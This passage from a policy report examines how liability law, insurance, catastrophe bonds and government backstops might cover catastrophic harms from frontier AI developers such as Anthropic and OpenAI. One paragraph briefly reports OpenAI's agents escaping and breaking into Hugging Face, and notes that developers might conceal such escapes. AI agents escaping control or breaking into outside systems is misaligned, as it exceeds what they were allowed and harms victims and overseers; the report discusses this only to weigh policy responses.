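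Suppose the routine company also has $50 billion, and spending on care reduces its $1 billion of yearly damages along the same curve. It can pay every claim in full, so it spends $150 million on care. The tail company, with the same assets and the same initial expected loss, spends nothing.

Limited assets also affect what a company sells. The tail company with $50 billion would pay an average of $50 million a year in damages, while outsiders would lose an average of $1 billion. The company therefore gains from launching any product that earns it more than $50 million a year.

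The dollar figures depend heavily on how much safety costs. If every halving of the risk cost $350 million instead of $35 million, a company would spend nothing on safety unless it had at least $500 billion in cash, which no developer has.

### What a developer could pay today

Anthropic's cash, short-term investments and proceeds from its public share sale total about $211 billion, based on the end-of-September balances in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). It also planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The private sale would bring the total to about $237 billion, as shown in the third row of the table.

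Few companies of any kind could pay more. Even before the share sale, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger cash reserves among non-bank companies, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Anthropic could pay for damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina's, estimated at $125 billion. But Friedman also cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, nearly seventy times what Anthropic has.

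The victims would also have to share the money with Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, and roughly $70 billion of that falls due within a year of September, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its suppliers could claim damages for the broken contracts, and American bankruptcy law would generally rank them equally with accident victims. If the suppliers claimed $200 billion and the victims $1 trillion, the victims would receive about $198 billion, or 20 cents for each dollar they had lost.

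Anthropic need not behave exactly like the company in the model. It is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. This allows it to spend more on safety than would be profitable. But under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce this duty, so the duty gives the public little protection if Anthropic gets the balance wrong.

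A real developer probably spends more on safety than the model predicts. Anthropic said that 6% of its computing power for AI research and development went to safety in a sample week in July, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If a quarter of that went to research and development, 6% of that portion would be about $135 million in six months, excluding salaries. Some of this work makes products more reliable for paying customers, so not all of the money goes toward reducing tail risk. The model is therefore a better guide to how limited assets change a company's incentives than to how much a real developer will spend.

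### Whether the owners' shares are enough to lose

In a catastrophe, Anthropic's owners would lose more than the company's cash. Its outstanding shares were worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If a catastrophe would make the shares worthless, Anthropic's owners already stand to lose more than the full $1 trillion loss in the tail case. In the model, they would want the company to spend the full $150 million or slightly more.

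A serious objection to the judgment-proof argument is that owners want to avoid an accident that would wipe out their shares, even if the company could not pay for all the damage. The shares could lose their value without a lawsuit, because customers or governments might abandon the company. Anthropic's seven founders, who control the company, together hold about 10% of it, worth some $150 billion at the price of the share sale.

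Victims still could not rely on the developer's shares for compensation, although the shares might keep some of their value. The asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville went bankrupt in 1982, and a trust for its victims later owned most of the reorganised company. But Johns-Manville could sell building materials without asbestos, whereas a developer whose main model had just caused a catastrophe might have no product that anyone would buy or that a government would let it sell.

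The share price is also an imperfect deterrent because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. A $10 trillion catastrophe would therefore cost them no more than a $1.3 trillion one. On the same curve, the larger loss would justify spending $265 million a year to reduce the risk, but shareholders would want to spend only $163 million, leaving the risk almost eight times too high.

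Much of the company's value also depends on staying ahead of its rivals. A safeguard that halves a 1 in 1,000 risk protects an average of $650 million of share value a year. But if the safeguard delays a new model and 0.1% of the company's value moves to a competitor, the owners lose $1.3 billion. They will reject the safeguard even if the public loses nothing when customers switch to the competitor.

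Finally, a share price gives the least protection when a company is small or failing. Buyers' estimates of Anthropic's value fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.1 trillion and $1.3 trillion in November. That drop would barely change the model's result. But a developer whose value had fallen from $1.3 trillion to $40 billion would be below the level at which taking care is profitable, and it might be desperate to release something. A start-up that has never been worth $40 billion would be below that level from the start.

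### What victims would have to prove

Liability deters a company only to the extent that it expects to lose its assets in court. Suppose the tail company has $237 billion, ignores its share price and thinks its victims would have a one in five chance of winning. It would then expect to lose about $47 billion if a catastrophe happened. Spending on care starts to save the company money only when that expected loss reaches $50 billion, so it spends nothing on care.

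Causation may be the hardest thing to prove. Courts usually ask whether the harm would probably have happened without the defendant. Suppose that terrorists with textbooks and a search engine have a 10% chance of building a working weapon, and an AI model raises that to 15%. One in three successful attacks would then be due to the model. Because the model probably didn't make the difference in any particular attack, the victims would lose, and the developer would pay nothing despite having increased the risk by half. If the model raised the chance to 25%, three in five successful attacks would be due to it, so the victims would win every time and the developer would pay for all five, including the two that would have happened anyway.

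Better evidence could separate these cases. A developer that runs its model on its own computers may have a record of what the attacker asked and what the model answered. If the attacker downloaded the model and ran it privately, there may be no record.

The developer can also argue that the attacker alone is responsible. When a criminal misuses a product, courts often hold only the criminal liable, unless the seller could have foreseen the crime. Frontier developers will find it hard to argue that they could not have foreseen such misuse, since they test their models for it and warn investors about it. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic acknowledges that its insurance may not cover all its potential liability for misuse by third parties or for the models' own behaviour. But a victim who shows that the attack was foreseeable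 may still have to show that a reasonable developer would have prevented it, which is difficult when there is little settled practice by which to judge the developer.

Court-awarded damages do not cover every loss. American courts generally refuse to compensate people who lost only money because of damage to someone else's property. If an attack destroyed equipment at a power station, its owner could claim for the equipment, but thousands of businesses that closed during the blackout might receive nothing. Damages for a death can go to relatives but cannot compensate the person who died. If damages excluded half of a $1 trillion loss, even a company with unlimited assets would spend only $115 million on precautions, leaving a 1 in 10,000 risk of that loss.

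### Strict liability

*Strict liability* is a duty to pay for harm caused, whether or not the defendant was careless. American courts already apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that strict liability should also cover harms from frontier AI.

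The strongest reason for moving to strict liability is that courts can't easily judge whether a developer was careful. They might notice that it skipped a standard test, but would struggle to say whether it should have spent another year on research or cancelled the model altogether. Under strict liability the developer has to consider those choices too, because it will pay for the harm whether or not it was careful. Trout adds that no-fault liability, or a rule that puts all liability on one party, fits best with using insurers to make companies safer.

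Strict liability does not increase the amount the company can pay, however, and Shavell's model shows that it can even lead to less care than negligence. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing after an accident. Suppose the tail company has $400 billion and a court would regard spending $150 million a year on care as reasonable. Under strict liability, the company spends only $104 million, because it ignores the $600 billion it could not pay. Under negligence, it spends the full $150 million, because escaping liability entirely is worth the extra $46 million.

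This advantage has limits. In the worked example, negligence produces full care only from companies with at least $368 billion. Anthropic, with $237 billion, would find it cheaper to be careless and risk bankruptcy. The result also assumes that the court knows what reasonable care is, which would itself reduce the need for strict liability. Strict liability therefore helps most when the developer can pay for an accident but a court would find its causes hard to judge.

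### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's most original proposal is to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Courts already award *punitive damages*, which go beyond compensation and usually punish malice or recklessness. Weil would also allow them when an AI system causes modest harm in a way that reveals a risk of far greater harm that the developer could neither insure against nor pay for. The extra damages would replace those that a lawsuit could not recover after the catastrophe.

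Suppose the tail company has $237 billion and a flaw in its product is twenty times as likely to cause a small warning incident as a catastrophe. A catastrophe would leave $763 billion of the $1 trillion in damage unpaid. The court can divide that $763 billion by twenty and charge the company about $38 billion for each warning incident, on top of ordinary compensation. The company can pay that, so it now faces the whole expected cost of its product. It will spend the full $150 million on care, provided that care makes both kinds of event less likely in the same proportion.

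The proposal helps even with smaller companies. A developer with $10 billion could not pay such an award in full, but it would lose its $10 billion twenty-one times as often, counting both the warning incidents and the catastrophe. In the model, its spending on care would therefore rise from nothing to about $72 million a year.

To set the award, however, a jury would have to estimate how much more likely the small incident is than the catastrophe, which is the kind of number that a regulator had found too uncertain to use. If the true ratio were two to one, the right award would be about $380 billion, and if it were two hundred to one, less than $4 billion. Expert witnesses who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe would disagree about the award by at least as much.

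American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation would rarely be lawful. For an incident that did $10 million of damage, that suggests a ceiling of about $90 million, rather than $38 billion. Weil's awards would probably need new legislation, and the Court might still reject them.

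The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the kind of incident Weil has in mind. OpenAI would owe the cost of the break-in under ordinary liability, and Weil's rule would also let a court consider, when setting damages, what might have happened if more capable agents had escaped in the same way. This would give every developer a reason to prevent small escapes, but also a much stronger reason to conceal them. If a catastrophe came without any smaller incident first, as with a single successful bioweapon, courts would have no earlier case in which to apply the rule.

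### Making the other developers pay

Friedman proposes *shared residual liability*, under which the other frontier developers would pay for the damage that remains after the responsible company has run out of money. He modelled the idea on the American state funds through which insurers cover a failed competitor's policies. The owners of American nuclear plants share a similar obligation under the Price-Anderson Act.

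If the responsible company had $237 billion and four rivals had $100 billion each, victims could collect up to $637 billion, only 64% of the loss in the tail case. Rivals' assets might also shrink after a catastrophe if customers and investors lost confidence in the whole industry.

Friedman cares about prevention at least as much as compensation. A company that would have to pay for its rivals' accidents has a reason to monitor those rivals. It might share its safety tools, insist on outside audits or form a joint insurance fund that charged dangerous members more. Large American law firms already run such funds, even though they compete for clients.

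In the worked example, the responsible company still stands to lose only its own $237 billion, so on its own it spends the same $78 million on care. Its four rivals together stand to lose $400 billion. If all five could agree and check that the money was well spent, they would raise the company's spending to about $127 million and reduce the risk from 1 in 4,700 to about 1 in 12,700. But no rival would pay for the extra care alone, because once the company is spending $78 million, another dollar reduces each rival's expected loss by only about 42 cents. At least three rivals would have to share the cost to make it worthwhile.

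The agreement is therefore the difficult part, because each rival would like the others to pay and none can easily inspect a competitor's unreleased models. Friedman suggests a legal exemption so that antitrust law does not block the agreement. But companies that have to approve one another's safety would have an excuse to keep out a new competitor.

A company might also take less care because someone else will bear the loss, a problem called *moral hazard*. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company lose everything before its rivals pay. But he thinks it might sometimes be better to keep the company in business, for instance if it were close to an important safety discovery. In the model, capping the company's share of the damages at $100 billion would cut its spending on care from $78 million to $35 million. Friedman would try to limit this drop by making the company repay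 its rivals over time.

Friedman's formula for dividing the unpaid damages among AI companies is meant to charge riskier companies more, but the measures of risk he suggests (computing power, model size and AI revenue) mostly reflect company size. Two equally large developers would pay the same even if one had much better safeguards, so the formula would not reward care as intended. Friedman also concedes that the scheme depends on ordinary liability law. If victims rarely win against the responsible company, its rivals face little risk of having to pay.

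### The dispute over liability shields

Some legislators have considered reducing developers' liability instead. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in 2026, proposed to protect frontier developers from lawsuits over "critical harms", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and it would have to publish its safety plans and reports. OpenAI supported the bill. Anthropic opposed it, although the bill would have protected Anthropic too.

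The same weaknesses in liability support a reasonable case for the bill. If a court could never collect $1 trillion and can't easily decide whether an AI model caused an attack, the threat of a lawsuit may do little to improve safety. It could still discourage companies from offering useful products, since nobody can predict what a jury will decide. Published safety plans would at least give the public some information before an accident, and a reckless developer could still be sued.

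But $1 billion is a very low threshold for companies of this size. Anthropic could pay for a $5 billion accident dozens of times over, so liability for that accident should work much as it does in the routine case. The largest developers can still pay for accidents that cause anywhere from $1 billion to over $200 billion in damages, and the bill would remove the threat of a lawsuit for ordinary carelessness in all of them. Publishing a safety plan is also much cheaper than carrying out a good one.

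The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took the opposite side. In September 2026 he told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold AI companies liable for what they build, and he urged Congress not to give them "a blank check on liability" (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later he told CNBC that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and that companies could not warn of a 10% chance of extinction and then ask the government for a liability shield. He said that would be good for the companies but bad for the American people (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

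Bessent was partly unfair to the companies when he spoke as if they had asked for a shield in return for slowing down. In his essay that month, Amodei had asked for something much narrower, a waiver to let competitors discuss certain safety questions. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill fits Bessent's description better.

His argument against a liability shield is sound for any accident that a developer could at least partly pay for. If the companies understand their systems better than the government does, they should not be able to pass the cost of their mistakes to the public. A shield would also weaken Weil's and Friedman's proposals, which both rely on victims being able to win in court.

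Bessent's claim that liability is the best safeguard is much weaker. It is least true of his own example, extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. He also said that the companies "can slow down any time they want to". In the worked example, the company with $237 billion could afford to spend $150 million on care, but because it could lose only its cash, it would choose to spend $78 million, even if its victims were certain to win.

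## Insurance and the limits of its capacity

A developer that could not pay for a catastrophe out of its own assets might buy insurance to cover one. Victims could then collect from a solvent insurer, which would have its own reasons to keep the developer careful. This works well for a company whose risks are routine. To cover a company that could cause a catastrophe, an insurer would need more money than all the world's reinsurers have, and would have to set a premium without the claims records that insurers normally use.

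### The cost of keeping $1 trillion ready

An insurer's premium has to cover its expected claims, its expenses and the cost of its *capital*, the money it keeps in reserve for years when claims are higher than average. The investors who supply this capital could invest it elsewhere, so they expect a return for leaving it at risk. Suppose they want 8% a year on top of what the reserve earns in safe investments.

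The routine company's insurer needs about $31 million of capital to cover claims in all but the worst year in a thousand. At 8%, that capital costs $2.5 million a year, which adds 0.25% to a $1 billion premium. The tail company's insurer needs $1 trillion, because its only possible claim is for that amount. At the same rate, the capital costs $80 billion a year, so the company would pay $81 billion to insure an expected loss of $1 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026).

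An 8% return is modest by recent standards. *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026) cites figures from the broker Aon showing that reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, earned an average of 15.5% a year on shareholders' money in the first half of 2026, while ordinary investment returns were about 4%. At that 11.5-point gap, a $1 trillion reserve would cost $115 billion a year, though disasters cost unusually little in those six months.

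An insurer can lower the cost by using one reserve to cover several risks that are unlikely to occur together. If five tail companies had independent risks and shared a single $1 trillion reserve, each would pay $17 billion a year. The reserve would fall short only if two catastrophes happened in the same year, about once in 100,000 years. With eighty such companies, the cost of capital would fall to $1 billion each. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and their risks are not independent because they use similar methods and face the same attackers.

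Reinsurers already share capital in this way between risks such as hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan. Aon put their combined capital at a record $800 billion in mid-2026. Gallagher Re, another broker, counted $648 billion at the end of 2025 using a narrower measure, according to ProgramBusiness' *Reinsurance Capital Hits Record $648 Billion in 2025, Gallagher Re Reports* (2026). Both figures are below $1 trillion, and the money already backs promises to pay for other disasters. Ordinary insurers also have capital, but they need it for their own policyholders.

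Investors can also take on disaster risk directly by buying *catastrophe bonds*, which lose their value if a specified disaster happens. At the end of June 2026, Artemis (2026) counted almost $65.6 billion of these bonds, less than 7% of the loss in the tail case. Aon's total already includes them, as part of the $144.5 billion it counts from alternative sources.

### Shared models, missing records and the winner's curse

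How much pooling helps depends on how closely the losses are related. Suppose N customers' losses each have standard deviation σ, and each pair of customers has correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated losses and 1 for losses that always strike together. The standard deviation of the average loss is then

σ × √(1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ)

As the insurer signs up more customers, this shrinks towards zero if ρ is zero, but never falls below σ√ρ if ρ is positive.

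A correlation of only 0.01 between the losses of the routine company's million customers raises the standard deviation of the yearly total from about $10 million to almost $1 billion, so the insurer needs far more capital.

Businesses that use the same AI model have correlated losses, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. The report cites Kevin Kalinich of Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that turned into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private verifiers for AI, sponsored the report, which recommends them.

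Insurers also lack information. Since the 1980s, they have used the actuary Baruch Berliner's nine-part test to judge whether they can cover a risk. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied it to generative AI in October 2025. CSIS reports that AI failed three parts and strained five more. The reasons for failure included the size of the largest possible loss and insurers' inability to see how their customers use AI.

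Ordinary claims give insurers little guidance on how to price catastrophic AI risk. A chatbot's false answer cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, and a deepfake of Arup's executives cost the engineering firm $25 million. Insurers also can't easily test the most dangerous models. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, and Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could only "price uncertainty rather than risk".

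The US government's terrorism insurance program, like AI insurance, has few past losses to draw on. It asks insurers to estimate the cost of imagined attacks, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes a similar exercise for AI. This would give insurers a better idea of how much a catastrophe might cost and which of their policies would have to pay, but not of how likely the catastrophe is.

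Competition makes poor estimates more dangerous. Suppose a policy's true expected cost is $10 million a year, and each insurer is equally likely to estimate $5 million, $10 million or $20 million. A single insurer has a one in three chance of charging too little. If five insurers bid and the developer takes the cheapest, the chance rises to 87%. The winning estimate averages $5.7 million, compared with $11.7 million across all five. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, because the insurer that most underestimates the risk wins the business.

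A year of claims would reveal that an insurer had underpriced a routine risk, but an insurer that underpriced a tail risk would probably collect premiums for decades, report high profits and take customers from rivals that had judged the risk correctly.

### The cover on offer

Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident fits these calculations. National Law Review reports that the company also told investors it might be unable to buy cover for some AI risks on reasonable terms, "or at all". Its filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

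The policies on sale cover only a tiny fraction of the possible losses. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That is 1/20,000 of the loss in the tail case. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has a commercial interest in describing a shortage, but brokers and the developers also report one.

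Insurers have been preparing to exclude AI from ordinary businesses' policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. National Law Review explains what each one removes from a general liability policy.

| Verisk form | Losses from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) |
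| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for a company's products and completed work |

By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers file separately in different states, so the number of companies involved is much smaller. CSIS puts it at more than 60 and says state officials approved over 80% of the requests. A filing gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, and some may never use it. AIG has said it has no current plans to do so. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers it will advise clients to leave any company that imposes such exclusions.

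These exclusions mostly concern everyday claims, such as a chatbot that defames someone or a robot that injures a worker. They matter a great deal to small businesses that use AI, but they have little to do with the lack of catastrophe cover, because a general liability policy that pays at most $1 million or $2 million could never have covered a $1 trillion loss. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars, argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", since existing policies were already paying some claims and a specialist market would develop. They may well be right about everyday claims, but a market that grew a hundredfold from $50 million policies would still cover only 0.5% of a $1 trillion loss.

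A single AI failure can set off many small claims. Rosanes writes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies that neither include nor exclude AI. If a flaw in one model led to valid claims of $1 million on 100,000 such policies, insurers would owe $100 billion for a risk they had never priced. Insurers can avoid this liability by excluding AI, but their customers would then bear the losses.

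### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance that covers only part of a loss can still be worth having if the insurer prevents accidents. But insurance also creates moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall under two conditions. Something must already be making companies too careless, which gives insurers room to improve matters, and the insurers' monitoring must prevent more harm than the moral hazard causes.

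A numerical example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose two companies could each cause a $5 billion accident. Each company's chance of an accident starts at 1 in 100 a year, and every $3.5 million it spends on care per year halves that chance. One company is a start-up with $50 million, and the other could pay the full damages.

| Yearly chance of an accident | Start-up with $50 million | Company that can pay in full |
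|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Full insurance at a fixed price | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Full insurance at a price that depends on care | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Without insurance, the start-up has too little to lose and spends nothing on care, while the richer company spends about $11.5 million. Full insurance at a fixed price removes the richer company's reason to spend, which makes its accidents ten times as likely. If the insurer can see how much care each company takes and sets premiums accordingly, the start-up can cut its premium from $50 million to $5 million by spending the same $11.5 million. Insurance can therefore make the start-up safer, but at best it leaves the richer company as safe as it was without insurance.

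Trout argues that frontier AI meets the first condition. He cites limited assets, competition, and the fact that safety research is expensive for the company that does it but also benefits its rivals. LawAI compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but isn't rewarded for it, while an insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house. An insurer that covered all the frontier developers could likewise gain from paying for research that no single developer would fund.

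Trout does not expect the market to create such an insurer on its own. He proposes a law that would require developers to insure against catastrophic risks but not routine ones. The law would encourage a specialist insurer, ideally a *mutual* owned by its policyholders, to cover the few major developers. This insurer would avoid the winner's curse because it would have no rival bidders. The law would also bar pure *captives*, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive holds its parent's money, so it adds no outside capital or independent inspector. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered using captives.

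Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), could profit from such a law, though he says that it did not fund the research.

In a 2025 study that CSIS summarises, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. Insurers set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. By reimbursing ransom payments, they arguably helped to finance the criminals they were insuring against. Schwarcz and Wolff recommend that regulators require companies to report AI incidents in a standard form, because insurers are unlikely to collect the data themselves.

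Trout's design deals with the first of these failures, since a single insurer has no competitor to undercut it. It does less about the second. Cyber insurers never developed good ways to see inside their clients' systems, despite having about two decades and several major breaches to learn from. A catastrophe insurer would probably have no major claims to learn from. The developers who own a mutual could also choose managers who inspect them leniently.

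Even a vigilant insurer can prevent only as much harm as the money at stake justifies. In the previous section's model, adding $20 billion of insurance to the $237 billion that Anthropic could pay would raise the sum at stake to $257 billion. Annual spending on care would rise from $78 million to about $82 million, still far below the $150 million that the risk justifies.

### The Price-Anderson Act

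The best-known example of compulsory catastrophe insurance covers American nuclear power. Private insurers would not cover reactors on their own in the 1950s, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and has since extended it to 2065. The Act divides the cost of an accident into layers. Bengio has called for governments to make AI developers buy liability insurance on this model.

| Layer | Who pays | How much |
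|---|---|---|
| Primary cover | The plant's private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Retrospective payments | The owners of about 95 reactors | Up to about $158 million per reactor, at no more than about $25 million a year |
| Above the liability cap of about $16 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The primary cover rose to $500 million in 2024, and the NRC last adjusted the retrospective payments for inflation in 2023. If an accident costs more than $500 million, every reactor owner must contribute, even those with perfect records. Because of the yearly limit, a full contribution takes more than six years to collect. A surcharge of up to 5% helps pay claims and legal costs, and brings the two layers to roughly $16 billion. After a serious accident, the owner also gives up most of its legal defences, so victims need not prove that anyone was careless.

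Once the two layers run out, the industry owes nothing more. The Act commits Congress to do whatever it decides is necessary to compensate the public fully, which could include charging the industry again. But it sets aside no money for this, so victims would depend on a future vote. The government originally promised up to $500 million itself, but in the 1970s Congress began replacing that promise with the retrospective payments.

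Insurers paid about $71 million for Three Mile Island, well within the first layer. The cost of an accident like Fukushima would far exceed both layers. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation and decontamination there would cost more than $100 billion.

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because reactor owners do not pay for the worst accidents they might cause. They are right in principle, but the size of the subsidy is very uncertain. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it in 1990 at about $22 million per reactor per year. In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation and got about $2.3 million. The result depends mainly on the probability of a kind of accident that has rarely happened. If the yearly chance of an accident with $100 billion in unpaid damages were 1 in 100,000, the subsidy would be worth $1 million a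 year, and if it were 1 in 1,000, $100 million.

The cap is also less generous to owners than it looks, because it saves an owner only money that the owner has. Suppose an accident causes $100 billion in damage. If the plant's owner has $5 billion, victims can collect $16 billion under the Act, compared with perhaps $5 billion without it. If the owner has $20 billion, the cap costs victims up to $4 billion. Many reactor owners are closer to the first case, so the Act's second layer probably helps victims more than its cap hurts them.

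The balance would be reversed for the largest AI developers. A $16 billion cap would excuse Anthropic from paying up to $221 billion that it could afford. In the model, Anthropic would then spend nothing on care, because spending is worthwhile only when it stands to lose at least $50 billion. A version for AI should therefore keep the layers but either drop the cap or set it above what the richest developer can pay.

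The retrospective layer would also be harder to fund. Five developers could raise $15 billion by contributing $3 billion each, but raising $1 trillion would take $200 billion from each. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which AIUC led, suggests about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. If the fund had $30 billion, the two layers would pay about 3% of the $1 trillion loss in the tail case.

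CSIS also notes that a nuclear accident is easy to identify because everyone knows where the reactors are. A faulty AI model, by contrast, could cause losses at thousands of businesses in different industries, and a court would have to decide which losses count as part of the same accident.

### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds would let developers bypass insurers. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that a developer set up a separate company to sell the bonds and keep the investors' money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly *coupon*, much like an insurance premium. If a specified AI catastrophe happens, the investors lose their money, which goes towards the damage. Because they pay in advance, their ability to cover the claim is not in doubt.

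AI Frontiers assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want an additional return of four to six times that for taking an unfamiliar risk, making the coupon 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would pay for $350 million to $500 million of cover. AI Frontiers estimates that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. That would be useful for an insurable disaster but would cover at most 0.5% of the loss in the tail case.

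In theory, bonds could be much cheaper than the $80 billion reserve. For a 1 in 1,000 risk, the same formula gives a coupon of 0.5% to 0.7%, or $5 billion to $7 billion a year for $1 trillion of cover. But investors would have to put up fifteen times the total invested in the world's catastrophe bonds, and accept a very small return for a risk they could not distinguish from one twice as large.

Another disadvantage of AI bonds for investors is that an AI catastrophe would probably bring down AI shares as well. Hurricanes have little effect on the stock market, so a hurricane bond rarely loses money at the same time as an investor's other holdings. AI Frontiers suggests that investors in AI bonds could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks, but somebody else would have to take the other side of that bet.

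The contract must also define a catastrophe. Payment could depend on a court judgment, which would be accurate but might take years. It could depend on something measurable, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, which would be quick but might not match the actual damage. Or it could depend on losses across the industry passing a threshold, which avoids arguments about whose model was responsible but weakens each developer's reason to be careful. To restore that reason, AI Frontiers proposes charging each developer a surcharge based on an independent safety rating. The bonds can then improve safety only if the rating is right, and nobody will have a record of catastrophes to check it against.

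### A government backstop

Unlike an insurer, a government does not need to keep $1 trillion in reserve, because it can borrow the money after the event. The US government has borrowed more than that in every year since 2020. A government could therefore insure the tail company for its expected loss of $1 billion a year instead of $81 billion. Taxpayers would take the risk that investors refuse at the lower price.

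Governments may already bear much of the catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that no government can credibly promise to give victims nothing after a disaster. If developers expect the public to pay, the government might as well charge them for that protection.

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop for losses beyond what the industry's own money can cover, and argues that if insurers cope without it, it "would never trigger and thus would cost nothing". For a tail risk, whether the backstop triggers is a poor measure of its cost. A free guarantee against the tail company's catastrophe would have a 99% chance of costing nothing over ten years, yet it would be worth $1 billion a year to the company, which might also take less care because of it. Congress would also have to define the trigger precisely to avoid disputes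 like the one that followed the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, when the drug company Merck and its insurers argued until 2024 over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion.

Fees based on risk would reduce the moral hazard. The government used to charge reactor owners for its nuclear guarantee, but it based the fee only on a plant's maximum power, so an owner could not lower it by running the plant more safely. Trout proposes a compulsory scheme in which AI developers pay a fee for each large training run, and a regular survey of experts determines how risky such runs are. If the fee matched the tail company's true risk at every level of care, the company would spend the full $150 million on care and pay a $50 million fee.

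Developers know the most about their own models, but they want the fee to be low. Trout would therefore pay experts using the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. If respondents predict that 20% will choose an answer and 30% do, everyone who chose it earns a bonus. People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than other people think it is, so answering honestly is the best way to earn the bonus, as long as most other respondents are honest too. Trout would make sure that independent experts outnumbered developers, and he might ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

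The method rewards experts for reporting their honest estimates, but those estimates can still be wrong. If they were a tenth of the true risk, the tail company would spend only $35 million on care and leave a 1 in 2,000 risk. Trout also recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient algorithms. Unless officials also adjusted it for each developer's safeguards, the fee would repeat the mistake he finds in the nuclear fee.

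He would spend the revenue on safety research through *quadratic financing*, which gives more public money to projects with many backers. A project that received $1 million from each of five developers would end up with $25 million, while one that received $5 million from a single developer would get no extra money. This would encourage developers to support research they all need, but they could cheat by agreeing to back each other's projects.

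None of these arrangements can price extinction, since nobody would survive to pay, and Trout acknowledges that this applies to governments too. The government would collect the fee he proposes in advance, so the fee could include an amount for extinction. But officials would have to base that amount on disputed survey answers, and no claim could ever show that it was wrong.

Insurance might still make extinction less likely if precautions against a $5 billion accident also prevented something worse. For instance, better network security protects customers' data and makes it harder to steal a dangerous model. But an insurer that covers only data breaches has no reason to pay for research into whether the model will obey the people who run it.

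## Competition between developers and between countries

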